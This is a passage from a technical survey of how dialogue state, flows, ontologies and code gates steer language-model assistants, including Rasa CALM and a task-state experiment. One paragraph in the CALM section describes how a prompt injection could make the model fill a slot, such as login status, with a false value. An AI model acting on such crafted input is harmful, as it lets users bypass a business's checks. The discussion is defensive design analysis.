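| Only the state, which code maps to a policy | 45.0% | 56.9% |

The last three prompts also define the states. The main comparison is between choosing a policy directly and writing the state before choosing. Writing the state first added 0.6 points for Llama (95 percent interval −2.9 to 4.0) and 3.3 points for GPT-OSS (0.0 to 6.7), and neither gain was statistically significant.

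Reading the definitions without writing a state helped both models significantly. Llama gained 9 points this way but lost nearly all of that gain when it also had to write the state. Chen and colleagues caution that the definitions closely paraphrase the policies, so they may have helped only by explaining the options again.

The models' behaviour changed more than the small average effects suggest. Llama asked for clarification in 15 percent of the cases that required it, but in only 0.8 percent when it had to write the state. GPT-OSS became better at recognising memories to ignore and worse at recognising those to update. A developer who added a state field to make an assistant more transparent could therefore change its behaviour without seeing much difference in overall accuracy.

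When code maps the written state to a policy, that state necessarily shows what the policy was based on. However, this arrangement was right only 45 and 57 percent of the time, because the models often wrote the wrong state.

In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the state themselves. The last column is simple arithmetic, since each state leads to exactly one policy:

| State supplied | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS-120B | Code |
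|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 53.1% | – |
| Correct | 52.7% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Wrong | 37.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

The label influenced the models' output but did not fully determine it. Some of their errors with the correct label probably occurred because this prompt didn't explain which policy went with which state. But the models also got many cases right despite a false label, which code cannot do. Code is therefore the better choice when the state is nearly always right, while a model that is also given the notes may do better when the state is unreliable.

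The researchers also tried to make the input more explicit by replacing the notes with structured entries for subject, attribute and value. Accuracy fell by about 8 points for both models, so a format that works well for a program evidently doesn't always work well for a language model.

The audit uses artificial examples and two models that are no longer among the strongest, and it examines only the choice of policy, not any action or reply. Its warning about test sets applies more widely. In the team's earlier set of 480 examples, a simple classifier based on word frequencies could predict 90 percent of the answers. A prompt that asked for the state seemed to help a great deal on that set, but it also changed several other things.

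### With and without a separate tracker

A tracker might still help a system complete whole tasks. Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *clem:todd*, had language models play both the user and the booking system in 117 tasks from MultiWOZ. In one design, a single model handled the whole conversation. In two others, separate calls to the model identified the intent, extracted the slots and wrote the reply. Either ordinary code ran these steps in a fixed order or a language model chose the next step. The table shows the share of bookings that succeeded:

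| Model | Single model | Steps in fixed order | Steps chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 65% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% | 41% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 43% | 52% |

Splitting the work into separate steps usually made performance worse, but those steps did not see the full conversation, and any reply in the wrong format ended the task. The results are therefore evidence against these particular pipelines more than against explicit state. In *Bridging Reasoning and Action* (2026), removing the step that converts a user's wishes into ontology slots substantially reduced task success.

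Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, isolated the tracker better. They took five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and gave each of them 1,000 MultiWOZ goals with a simulated user. By default, the model wrote its database query straight from the transcript. In other versions, it first wrote out a complete table, or T5, a much smaller model trained for the purpose, wrote the table. The averages were:

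| How the system produces the query | Query exactly right | Correct queries kept | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | – | 27.2% |
| Model writes a table first, with ten examples | 39.3% | 52.3% | 36.3% |
| Trained T5 tracker | 54.9% | 65.4% | 37.2% |
| Selective corrections to the model's query | 62.1% | 96.5% | 37.1% |
| Query built from the true state | 98.3% | – | 42.3% |

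Both kinds of tracker improved the results, and the small trained one wrote much better queries than the large models did from their own tables. But it caused errors in about a third of the queries the model would have got right without it.

The selective method avoids most of this damage. A small classifier reads the model's internal activations to estimate which slots matter, and code takes the missing values from the user's words, leaving the rest of the query unchanged. The method is less transparent, however, because the system never writes a complete table that a person could inspect.

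Models need this help partly because old values stay in the transcript after the user changes them. Dokme and Heck took queries in which a model had used an outdated value and blocked its access to the old mention. This fixed 17 of 28 such queries (61 percent) for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 47 of 121 (39 percent) for a Llama model with 8 billion. Blocking unrelated text fixed only 7 to 11 percent.

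Larger models are much better at telling which value is current. In a test with pairs of nearly identical conversations, the same small Qwen model got both conversations right in only 3 percent of pairs, compared with 72 percent for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A separate tracker may therefore add less to a stronger model. Better tracking also has a limited effect on task completion. Even when Dokme and Heck built the query from the true state, the five models completed only 42 percent of the tasks.

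## Language models inside a written structure: Rasa CALM and an ontology-steered interviewer

A correct table of slots helps little if a language model then chooses the wrong step. Some developers therefore let code choose the steps and use the model only to interpret what people write. Rasa, a company that makes software for building chatbots, does this in CALM, short for Conversational AI with Language Models. Others let the model write the reply but have software generate exact instructions for it at every turn. Three researchers in France built a practice interviewer for job applicants this way, drawing the instructions from an ontology.

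Each system has a human-written procedure that other people can read. CALM executes its procedure in code, whereas the interviewer only instructs its language model to follow one.

### From messages to commands

Industrial chatbots have long sorted each message into one of a fixed list of intents. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes three problems with this approach. Developers struggle to keep intents distinct when there are several hundred of them. Customers also tend to describe their situation rather than name a task, so "I lost my wallet" could call for blocking a card or replacing one. Finally, if the chatbot asks "Are you traveling in economy class?" and the customer answers "sadly", a classifier that looks at one message at a time has little basis for interpreting the answer, although anyone who has seen the question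 understands it.

In CALM, a language model reads the transcript and translates the latest message into commands, usually one to three. For "sadly", the command is SetSlot(economy_class, true). The paper lists seven commands, none of which moves money. They let the model start a task, cancel one, fill a slot, mark a message as small talk, request an answer from a knowledge base, hand the customer over to a person, or ask which of several tasks the customer meant.

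The code moves the money, following a written procedure called a flow. In simplified notation, the paper's longer example of a transfer looks like this:

```
transfer_money
  collect   recipient
  collect   amount
  action    check_funds        (too little? say so, ask for the amount again)
  collect   confirmation       (always ask)
  action    execute_transfer   (only if confirmation is true)
```

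Each "collect" step fills a slot, and the system asks for the value if the customer hasn't already given it. The developer also gives each slot a type (the recipient is text, the amount is a number) and writes the questions. The flow doesn't specify how customers might phrase things or in what order they might mention them, so developers avoid much of the rule-writing that made workflows laborious to build in OntoVPA.

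The code keeps the active flows on a stack, with the newest on top, and runs the top one until it needs an answer. Larsson and Traum's information state had a similar stack for open questions. CALM comes with ready-made flows, called repair patterns, for corrections, interruptions, cancellations and other common detours. Developers can replace any of these patterns.

### A bank transfer with a correction and a digression

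The table follows a conversation that combines several of the paper's examples. A customer wants to send John some money, changes the amount at the last moment and asks about something else in the same message.

| What the customer does | Commands from the model | Stack, newest flow first | What the code does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to transfer money to John | StartFlow(transfer_money), SetSlot(recipient, John) | transfer_money | Asks for the amount |
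| Says $100 | SetSlot(amount, 100) | transfer_money | Checks the funds, then asks the customer to confirm $100 to John |
| Changes it to $110 and asks for the balance | SetSlot(amount, 110), StartFlow(check_balance) | check_balance, transfer_money | Acknowledges the new amount, reports the balance, returns to the transfer and asks the customer to confirm $110 |
| Agrees | SetSlot(confirmation, true) | transfer_money | Makes the transfer |

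The correction uses the same command as a first answer. The slot already has a value, so the code runs the correction pattern, which replaces 100 with 110. The question about the balance puts a second flow on top of the stack. When that flow ends, the code removes it and goes back to the transfer. Whoever wrote the transfer flow didn't have to plan for the correction or the question.

They should still check whether the code tests the funds again after a correction, since the account might hold $105. They can find out by reading the flow and the correction pattern or by trying the case once, and the code will do the same for every customer. For sensitive details, Rasa also describes how to make the system ask for confirmation before it changes a slot.

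The slots and the stack accurately record what the code acts on, but they don't fully explain the commands, because the model produces those from the transcript. If the customer later writes "send him another 20", the model has to infer that "him" is John, and the command will contain the name but not how the model found it. In OntoVPA, a rule searched the stored facts for the right person or place, so a developer could follow the search. In CALM, Bocklisch and colleagues chose to have the model resolve all such references.

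### Valid but wrong

The design doesn't prevent the model from issuing a valid but wrong command. The model could translate "$110" as SetSlot(amount, 1100), and the code would accept it because the slot exists and 1100 is a number. The model could also start the flow for cancelling a card when the customer wanted to freeze it. If the flow includes a confirmation question, a customer who reads it may catch the wrong amount.

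The model also has to interpret the answer to that question. In one of the paper's test conversations, a customer about to send $50 says yes and asks in the same message whether there are any fees. The system replies that there are none and completes the transfer. If there had been a fee, a system that worked in the same order would have mentioned it and sent the money before the customer could respond.

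A customer can't persuade the model to skip the funds check or invent a discount procedure, because the model has no command for either and its commands can only refer to existing flows and knowledge bases. Bocklisch and colleagues write that this makes it impossible for a malicious user to override the business logic with a prompt injection, a message crafted to make a model disregard its instructions.

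That is right about the order of the steps and the conditions between them. But the conditions depend on the slots, and a crafted message could lead the model to fill a slot with a false value. A bank that wants to be sure customers have logged in should therefore get their login status from its login system, not from a slot that the model can fill.

Developers control the model's choice of commands only through instructions in the prompt. The prompts in *LLM Command Generators*, a page in Rasa's current documentation, give the model the available flows and slots, the active flow, the values collected so far and the conversation. They also include instructions, such as not to cancel a flow unless the user explicitly asks. The version for GPT-5.2 adds an instruction not to validate values, because the system will do so later. Rasa has tuned separate prompts for different models from OpenAI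 and Anthropic, which suggests that the same wording doesn't work equally well for all of them. A bank that switches models may find that some messages produce different commands, even though its flows haven't changed.

A developer can also run an older intent classifier alongside the language model. If the two try to fill the same slot with different values, the system uses the classifier's value, regardless of their order in the configuration. By default, the system doesn't call the language model when the classifier has already started a flow or filled the slot the system asked about.

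Several optional features loosen the structure. CALM normally sends replies that the developer wrote. A language model can rephrase them, but Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new wording may not preserve the exact meaning. CALM can also generate small talk freely, though this is off by default. Newer versions can pass part of a task to sub-agents, where the flow no longer fixes every step. An auditor of a CALM assistant would need to know which of these features the developer had switched on.

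Some designs give the model even less freedom than CALM does. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba in which an expert's procedure runs as code and calls a model for limited sub-tasks. The model never decides the path, whereas in CALM it decides part of the path by choosing which flow to start.

### The vendor's tests and other people's

Bocklisch and colleagues, who all worked at Rasa, compared CALM with an assistant built in Rasa's older, intent-based style. Both assistants handled a bank account with travel rewards, and each was tested on 71 scripted conversations averaging 7.8 turns. CALM used GPT-4 to interpret messages.

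| Kind of conversation | Number | CALM passed | Intent-based assistant passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer simply answers each question | 24 | 24 | 22 |
| Corrections | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Digressions | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Cancellations | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Values that need checking | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ambiguous requests | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 71 | 68 (95.8%) | 34 (47.9%) |

The two assistants did almost equally well when customers simply answered each question. Nearly all of the difference came from the other 47 conversations, of which CALM passed 44 and the older design passed 12.

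The intent-based assistant scored 0 out of 13 on corrections, but a developer can write rules to handle them. The comparison was between assistants that had taken similar effort, measured in lines of code and data (1,169 for CALM and 1,713 for the other), and CALM's repair patterns came with the software. The result is therefore better evidence of how much work those patterns save than of what each design could achieve.

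The developers of both assistants also used the 71 conversations as a guide while building, so these were not unseen cases. The tests varied what customers did but not how they worded it, although coping with unexpected wording is the main reason to use a language model here. Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge the limited wording and say that running both systems side by side with real users would be a better test.

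Rasa's later *Cut AI Assistant Costs by 77.8% with Business Logic-Enhanced LLMs* (2024) compares CALM with an agent built with LangGraph, a framework in which the language model handles both the conversation and the procedure. Only one of the agent's five conversations about travel was free of problems. In another, it offered a hotel stay from 22 to 20 April. Across all the cost tests, the agent averaged $0.10 per message and CALM $0.04, a saving of 60 percent. The 77.8 percent in the title applies only to conversations in which users changed their minds. The agent was the example from a LangGraph tutorial, and five conversations are a very small sample. Even so, Rasa still relied on this benchmark in 2026 on a page comparing itself with its competitors.

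Zeng and Yan (2025) assessed CALM in *ADL* as outsiders, though they make a rival system. They rewrote some of Rasa's example banking tasks in ADL, their own language for describing chatbots, and compared the two versions by reading them. They concluded that CALM gives fine control over what the assistant says and does but makes unforeseen situations harder to handle, and that the field lacks a suitable benchmark.

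One of Zeng and Yan's examples leaves out a step, an error that neither design prevents. In CALM's flow for blocking a card, a customer who orders a replacement and confirms the address reaches a final step that marks the old card as inactive. ADL lets developers write the same procedure as a prompt in ordinary English. In Zeng and Yan's prompt, the model must update the old card if the customer declines a replacement or says the address is wrong, but the prompt doesn't include that instruction for when the address is right. A model might update the card anyway. Code with the same omission would fail to update it every time, although a reviewer who compared the two versions could find the omission before a customer did.

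Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Stanford provide stronger evidence for the general approach in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*. Their system has a similar division of labour. A language model translates the user's message into changes to a form called a worksheet. Code then determines what the system should do, such as ask for a missing value, request confirmation or report a result, and a model puts this into words. The model that interprets the message receives only the worksheets and one previous turn, whereas CALM's receives the whole transcript.

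In one study, 62 people tried to book restaurants, submit support tickets or enrol in courses. These agents met the user's goal 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent for agents in which the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, called the functions itself. On a separate set of recorded conversations, the structured system with the much smaller GPT-4o-mini also did better than GPT-4 Turbo without the structure.

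A difference of 61 percentage points is too large to dismiss, even though the team was testing its own system. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because the structured agents also had a better record of the conversation and searched for information differently. The gap would probably be smaller with the models of late 2026, which are far ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. A later section describes an experiment that separates the effect of instructing a model to follow a rule from that of enforcing the rule in code.

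*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) also provides a little independent evidence on interpretation alone. It describes an agent for training child-helpline staff in which written rules about beliefs, desires and intentions govern the conversation. It reports that, on 12 examples containing 14 intents, a language model recognised all 14, the rule-based system 12 and the median human coder 13. This fits Rasa's case for replacing the classifier, but the sample is small and the language model recognised only two more intents than the rule-based system.

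### An interviewer that takes instructions from an ontology

Code can run a bank transfer because the transfer consists of a few definite actions. But in a job interview, the recruiter has to respond in a suitable tone to whatever the candidate says, and no developer could write all the replies beforehand. In *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice*, Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026) therefore let a language model write every reply and use an ontology to work out what kind of reply to request.

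Their interview has five phases:

1. The interviewer makes small talk.
2. The candidate describes their background and how it relates to the job.
3. They discuss a technical topic from the candidate's field.
4. They debate a controversial topic that the interviewer chooses.
5. The interviewer sums up and ends the conversation.

Each phase has its own prompt. The number of messages from the candidate determines when the next phase begins, so the system doesn't depend on the model to decide when to move on.

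Within a phase, the ontology also sets the style of the next reply through three properties: language level, emotional load (charged or not) and polarity (negative, neutral or positive). The language levels come from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages and run from A1 (beginner) through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2.

To infer the candidate's level, the system measures 44 linguistic features of each message. The researchers trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these features, to predict the level. They then turned the tree's branches into logical definitions in the ontology, so that a reasoner can conclude that a message belongs to a level such as B1. A person can trace that conclusion back to the features, but it can still be wrong, and a short answer such as "Yes, for two years" gives any method little evidence of the candidate's level. Two neural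 classifiers determine emotional load and polarity, and nobody can trace their outputs in this way.

The ontology then looks at the last three messages from the candidate. With $\ell_t$ for the level of the current message, it defines a class called MaxB:

$$\text{MaxB}(u_t) \iff \exists i \in \{0,1,2\}:\ \ell_{t-i} \in \{\text{B1},\text{B2}\}\ \wedge\ \forall i \in \{0,1,2\}:\ \ell_{t-i} \notin \{\text{C1},\text{C2}\}$$

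In words, at least one of the three messages is at level B and none is higher. One of the ontology's axioms uses this class to set the interviewer's level in the second phase:

$$\forall u:\ \text{MaxB}(u) \wedge \text{PhaseTwo}(u) \Rightarrow \text{nextCharacteristic}(u, \text{A2})$$

Suppose a candidate's last three messages were at A2, B1 and B2, and the interview is in its second phase. The current message belongs to MaxB, and the reasoner infers that the next reply should be at A2. If one of the three had been at C1, the axiom would not apply. The program gives the language model the result as a short label, such as "ProficiencyLevel: A2", placed before the text the model has to write.

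A candidate can use these definitions to find out exactly why the interviewer's language model was asked to use simple language, but the model may not follow that request.

### The phases worked, the style did not

Gendron and colleagues expected that a small model would be unable to use the labels without training, so they trained two: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). In each training step, the model received a random open question and a random combination of labels. A program measured the style of a group of its answers and rewarded those that matched the labels. This method, called group relative policy optimisation, needs no examples written or labelled by people.

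The table shows how often the measured style matched the request. The second column gives the score for guessing at random.

| Property | Guessing | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language level | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Polarity | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Emotional load | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Before training, the requested language level had almost no effect on either model's output. After training, Llama matched the requested level 29 percent of the time, and its average error fell from 1.92 levels to 1.31. A candidate at B1 would still often get an interviewer speaking at the wrong level. Training had practically no effect on emotional load.

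Llama's gain on polarity looks much better, but the paper's Matthews correlation coefficients cast some doubt on it. The coefficient is 0 when answers are unrelated to requests and 1 when they match perfectly. On polarity, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.15 for Llama, but from 0.20 to 0.40 for Qwen. So the training may have taught Qwen more about following polarity requests, even though Llama ended with the higher accuracy.

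Three evaluators with a background in computer science then played job candidates with different specialities. They held 30 conversations of 12 turns each, some with the original Llama and some with the trained version. The interviewer followed the phases reliably, though the paper supports this with typical excerpts and doesn't give a success rate. In one conversation, the interviewer moved from the technical discussion to the debate by remarking that some people might doubt the candidate's use of data on human performance and asking how the candidate would respond.

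The style was much less reliable. At the end of one interview, the ontology asked for a neutral summary at B1 without emotional load, and the classifiers and the ontology found a positive, emotionally charged one at C1. To see whether people agreed with the automatic measurements, each evaluator labelled the replies without knowing what the ontology had requested. The table gives the share of replies that matched the request:

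| Who judged the reply | Load: original | Load: trained | Polarity: original | Polarity: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Evaluator 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Evaluator 3 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The human evaluators judged the emotional load correct far more often than the classifiers did. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the classifiers treated whole replies as emotional because so many opened with a polite phrase ("That's great!"). For polarity, evaluators and classifiers gave similarly low scores, close to the one third that guessing would produce.

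This disagreement also matters for the training, because the rewards depended on automatic measurements of style. If those measurements are inaccurate for polite replies, the model was trained on faulty rewards. That may be one reason why two of the three evaluators found the emotional load less accurate after training than before.

The live test had only three evaluators and no clear trend among them, so it can't show whether users would notice the training. Gendron and colleagues had built a demonstration for a larger study but had not yet run that study. Their models were also small, and a stronger model might well follow the same labels better without special training, which would be easy to test.

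### Reachable outputs and controllable models

When the interviewer misses the requested level, the label may be badly worded, or the model may be unable to write at that level in this conversation, whatever the prompt. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these cases apart, using definitions from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and robots.

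They treat a conversation as a system that starts from an opening $x_0$. At each turn someone supplies an input $u$ from a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible prompts, and a measuring program assigns the model's reply a value $y$, for example its language level. The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of prompts can produce by turn $t$:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t) = \{\,y \;:\; \exists\, u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ such that } y_t = y\,\}$$

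The model is controllable on a set of values $\mathcal{Y}'$ if there is a turn by which those values are reachable from every opening:

$$\exists\, t:\quad \mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t) = \mathcal{Y}' \quad \text{for all } x_0$$

Because "every opening" is a strict condition, the researchers also define a weaker version, in which each value must be reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the openings. In their example, the desired property is sentence length. If three of four openings can lead to a five-word sentence, that length counts as controllable at $\alpha = 0.25$.

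A model can be controllable in this sense without following instructions. One that wrote at C1 whenever prompted for A2, and at A2 whenever prompted for C1, would count as controllable on those levels because it could reach both. Cheng and colleagues separately measure how closely the output follows the request, which they call calibration. A developer who wants to settle in advance what a system will do needs both controllability and calibration.

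Nobody can try every prompt, so the toolkit samples them. Suppose there are $N$ possible values and we want to find all that occur in at least a share $p$ of replies. The chance that $m$ independent samples all miss a particular one of these is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

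and at least $N$ samples in any case. For the six language levels, with $p$ and $\delta$ both at 5 percent, 94 sampled prompts are enough for one opening. The calculation needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to write stories with a given formality score from 0 to 1. After each attempt, they told the model the requested score and the score its story had received. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns, even though the researchers set $\alpha$ at 0.1 and tolerated an error of 0.1. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

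The models often overcorrected in response to feedback. For instance, after a model was told that its story was too informal, its next story could be much too formal, even though the two numbers showed how far off the first had been.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts could produce a wider range of formality as model size increased, but the models' accuracy in matching the requested formality improved little beyond 4 billion. The largest model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Calibration also varied greatly by task: Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for even or odd numbers or for a text of a certain length, but poorly calibrated on formality.

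These results make the interviewer's trouble with style less surprising, since a small model can follow one kind of instruction well and another hardly at all. They don't show how controllable a leading model of late 2026 is. The guarantees hold only for the chosen model, prompts, openings and measuring program, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each application. The test would also be unreliable if the measuring program misjudged replies, as the interviewer's classifiers seem to have done with polite ones.

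Sampling is also a weak way to show that a system will never do something. The method disregards outcomes rarer than $p$. To be 95 percent sure of detecting a forbidden reply that occurs once in a million, a developer would need about 3 million samples, and the result would not cover users who write differently from the sampled prompts. In CALM, a developer can read the five steps of the flow to establish that no transfer takes place unless the confirmation slot contains "true", but would still need to test how often the model puts that value there by mistake.

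## Showing, telling or enforcing: an experiment on task state and language-model agents

CALM and the job interviewer differ in task, model and how much they enforce in code, so comparing them can't show what the enforcement contributes. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues gave language models the same projects under four conditions, which differed in how strongly the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps acted on the model.

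### The project and its state

In each episode, the model acts as an agent handling a company's equipment purchase. A brief lists the steps, often 10 or 15, such as selecting a vendor, setting up a budget code and obtaining an insurance certificate. Some steps have prerequisites. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one partway through and sometimes mentions a step the agent has already finished. Under the brief, the agent must perform each step once and repeat it only if the user explicitly orders a redo.

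Every request has a new work-order number, and every step has a completion code that appears only in the brief. The agent performs a step by writing a line such as "ref RC-4808/#W1941", which the researchers call a booking. The code identifies the step, and the work-order number shows that the agent performed it for this request rather than citing an old booking. A program can score the episode by exact matching, without another model as judge.

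The record of the project, which Zhang and colleagues call a task-state machine, consists of a set of steps $V$, a set of prerequisites $E$, a status $\sigma$ for each step, and a set $\alpha$ of finished steps that the user has ordered the agent to redo. A pair $(u,v)$ in $E$ means that step $v$ requires step $u$. The status follows from events:

$$\sigma(v)=\begin{cases}\text{CANCELLED} & \text{if the user has cancelled } v\\ \text{DONE} & \text{if a receipt for } v \text{ exists}\\ \text{BLOCKED} & \text{if some } u \text{ with } (u,v)\in E \text{ is not DONE}\\ \text{TODO} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

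The first line that applies determines the status. Only a valid booking counts as a receipt, so an agent that just writes "the contract is signed" does not change the status.

The four conditions were as follows:

| Condition | What the agent receives | Can it still book a forbidden step? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The brief and the conversation so far | Yes |
| Checklist | Also the correct status of every step, with each message | Yes |
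| Instruction | Also one line about the requested step, such as "already DONE. Do not redo it" | Yes |
| Gate | The same instruction | No, code refuses the booking |

In the instruction and gate conditions, a separate call to the same model works out which step the user means. The researchers call this component the matcher. Code then looks up the step's status and writes the instruction. The gate refuses a booking of step $v$ when

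$$\sigma(v)\in\{\text{CANCELLED},\text{BLOCKED}\}\quad\text{or}\quad \big(\sigma(v)=\text{DONE}\ \text{and}\ v\notin\alpha\big)$$

Like the mask on a Hybrid Code Network, the gate works whatever the model outputs. But its state can be wrong, because the model extracts the plan from the brief and updates it when the user changes something. The checklist is always right because it comes from the program that generated the episode.

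### One request under four conditions

The introduction's example of an agent booking an insurance certificate twice comes from this experiment. The certificate was step 10, and the agent first booked it at message 15, under work order #W1941. At message 20 the user mentioned it again with a new number, #W7375, but did not ask for it to be redone.

With only the transcript, the agent booked the certificate again under #W7375, as it did with the checklist. With the instruction, it replied that it had completed the step under #W1941 and that "no further action is required". In the gate condition, it cited the old booking, so the gate had nothing to block. If the agent had written #W7375, the code would have blocked it because step 10 was DONE and not in $\alpha$.

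At message 37 the user reported a problem with the earlier result and ordered a redo. This put step 10 in $\alpha$, and a new booking was now correct. An agent that had learned never to repeat a step would have failed here.

### Results for three models

An episode counts as a success only if the agent makes no errors. The table gives the share of successful episodes on ten-step projects, with 128 episodes per entry. Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B are open models. "With reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before each reply.

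| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

For Qwen3-235B without reasoning, each row of the table shows a statistically significant gain over the row above. The score is strict. Working from the transcript alone, this model handled 91 percent of the scored messages correctly, but each episode had 16 of them.

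The gate's 98 percent score mostly measures whether the gate's own state was right, and is weak evidence about the model. A program with no memory that tried to book every request scored 99 percent behind the same gate.

With reasoning, neighbouring rows did not differ significantly on ten-step projects. On projects with 15 steps and more prerequisites, the checklist raised the reasoning model's result from 63 to 88 percent, and the gate (93 percent) was no better than the instruction (95 percent).

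The scores in the middle rows depend on how some refusals are counted. An agent sometimes refused a request but included a booking line in the refusal, and the researchers counted that as a booking. When they counted it as a refusal, Qwen3-235B scored 50, 79, 90 and 98 percent, and the checklist and the instruction no longer differed significantly. Counting it as a booking is right if software executes every valid line regardless of the surrounding text. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the experiment so that each step was a tool call. In that version, the same model scored 34, 62, 96 and 98 percent over 50 episodes, so the instruction's advantage over the checklist doesn't depend on how these refusals are counted.

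The third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is stronger, and its results depended heavily on whether the brief included a sentence saying that each step should happen only once. The original brief did not. With that brief, on 15-step projects, DeepSeek with reasoning succeeded in 38 percent of episodes from the transcript, 94 percent with the checklist, and 97 percent with either the instruction or the gate. The researchers then revised the order of the requests and tested the transcript condition with and without the sentence. DeepSeek with reasoning completed 16 of 32 episodes without it and all 32 with it.

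A developer with a strong model should therefore check whether the rules are clear before building a gate. But 32 perfect episodes are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 89 percent, which would be far too low for a system that makes payments, for example. The sentence also wasn't enough for every model, since DeepSeek without reasoning rose only from 4 to 11 successes out of 32.

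### What the model did with a correct checklist

To find out why a correct checklist helped so little, Zhang and colleagues selected 248 points where a user mentioned a finished step again. They kept the conversation before each point fixed, changed one thing and sampled eight replies. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B repeated the step. The system prompt is the block of standing instructions at the top of the conversation.

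| What the researchers changed | Step repeated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Added the checklist to the user's message | 10% |
| Added the checklist to the system prompt | 21% |
| Added "already done, do not redo" to the user's message | 1% |
| Added the same instruction to the system prompt | 9% |
| Rewrote the model's earlier booking as ordinary prose | 36% |
| Erased the model's earlier reply | 79% |

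In a run with one reply per moment, the model repeated the step 52 times, and 42 of those replies never mentioned that the step was already done. They named the step, confirmed that its prerequisites were complete and booked it. The model had checked whether the step was allowed to start, but not whether it still needed doing. The last two rows suggest that the model mainly recognised finished work from its own booking lines.

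The position of the text strongly affected success. When the researchers moved all the instructions to the system prompt, success on ten-step projects fell from 84 to 39 percent. With the gate, it fell from 98 to 66 percent, because refusing a wrong booking doesn't lead the agent to the right one.

In 58 of its 103 repeats, Qwen3.6-35B stated that the step was done and that it would not book it again, then wrote the booking line anyway. When actions were tool calls, it repeated only 2 percent of finished steps. Its results with text bookings therefore probably overstate how often it would repeat work in a real system.

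The researchers also let Qwen3-235B keep its own list of what was done. The program showed the model this list at every turn, but nobody checked it. The model succeeded in 70 percent of ten-step episodes with its own list and 55 percent with the correct checklist. On the harder 15-step projects, it succeeded in 79 percent with its own list and 59 percent with the correct one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model adheres more closely to a status it has written than to one it has only read.

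That explanation is doubtful. If booking lines inside refusals don't count as bookings, the gap on ten-step projects shrinks to 81 versus 79 percent. In 44 of the 46 cases where the agent repeated a step when the user mentioned it again, its own list already marked the step as DONE. In a simpler test of memory labels, Chen and colleagues found no significant gain from having a model write the state first.

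Agents did far worse when retrieval memory was their only record. They saw the brief, the last two exchanges and a few items that software had retrieved for their similarity to the new request. Agents given the five most similar past exchanges succeeded in 0 of 128 ten-step episodes and 2 of 128 episodes on the harder projects. Agents using Mem0, a memory system that stores extracted facts, had no successes in either group. The agents failed mostly by leaving steps undone. Past messages that resemble a request don't contain everything relevant to it, such as whether all of a step's prerequisites are complete.

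Adding the five retrieved exchanges to the full transcript raised success on ten-step projects from 38 to 67 percent. Adding Mem0's notes instead gave 43 percent, which was not significantly better than the transcript alone. The exchanges contained the agent's original booking lines, while Mem0 restated them in prose. This fits the finding that the model recognised its own booking lines much better than a description of them.

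### When the explicit state is wrong

A gate enforces whatever its record contains, including mistakes. To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped DONE entries and dropped prerequisites in the gate's state, using 15-step projects and Qwen3-235B without reasoning:

| Average errors introduced per episode | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
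| 6.5 | 6% |

Some errors caused failure much more often than others. In episodes with exactly one error, a step falsely recorded as DONE caused failure in 12 of 12 cases. When the user asks for the step, the agent reads in its instruction that the step is finished, tells the user so, and never does the work. A missing DONE entry caused failure in 7 of 14 cases. A missing prerequisite caused failure in none of 16, since it matters only if someone asks for the step too early.

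Most of the harm came from an agent that obeyed a false instruction, so a more obedient model would not have helped. The researchers calculated that rebuilding the list of finished steps from a separate log of accepted bookings would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the errors had changed.
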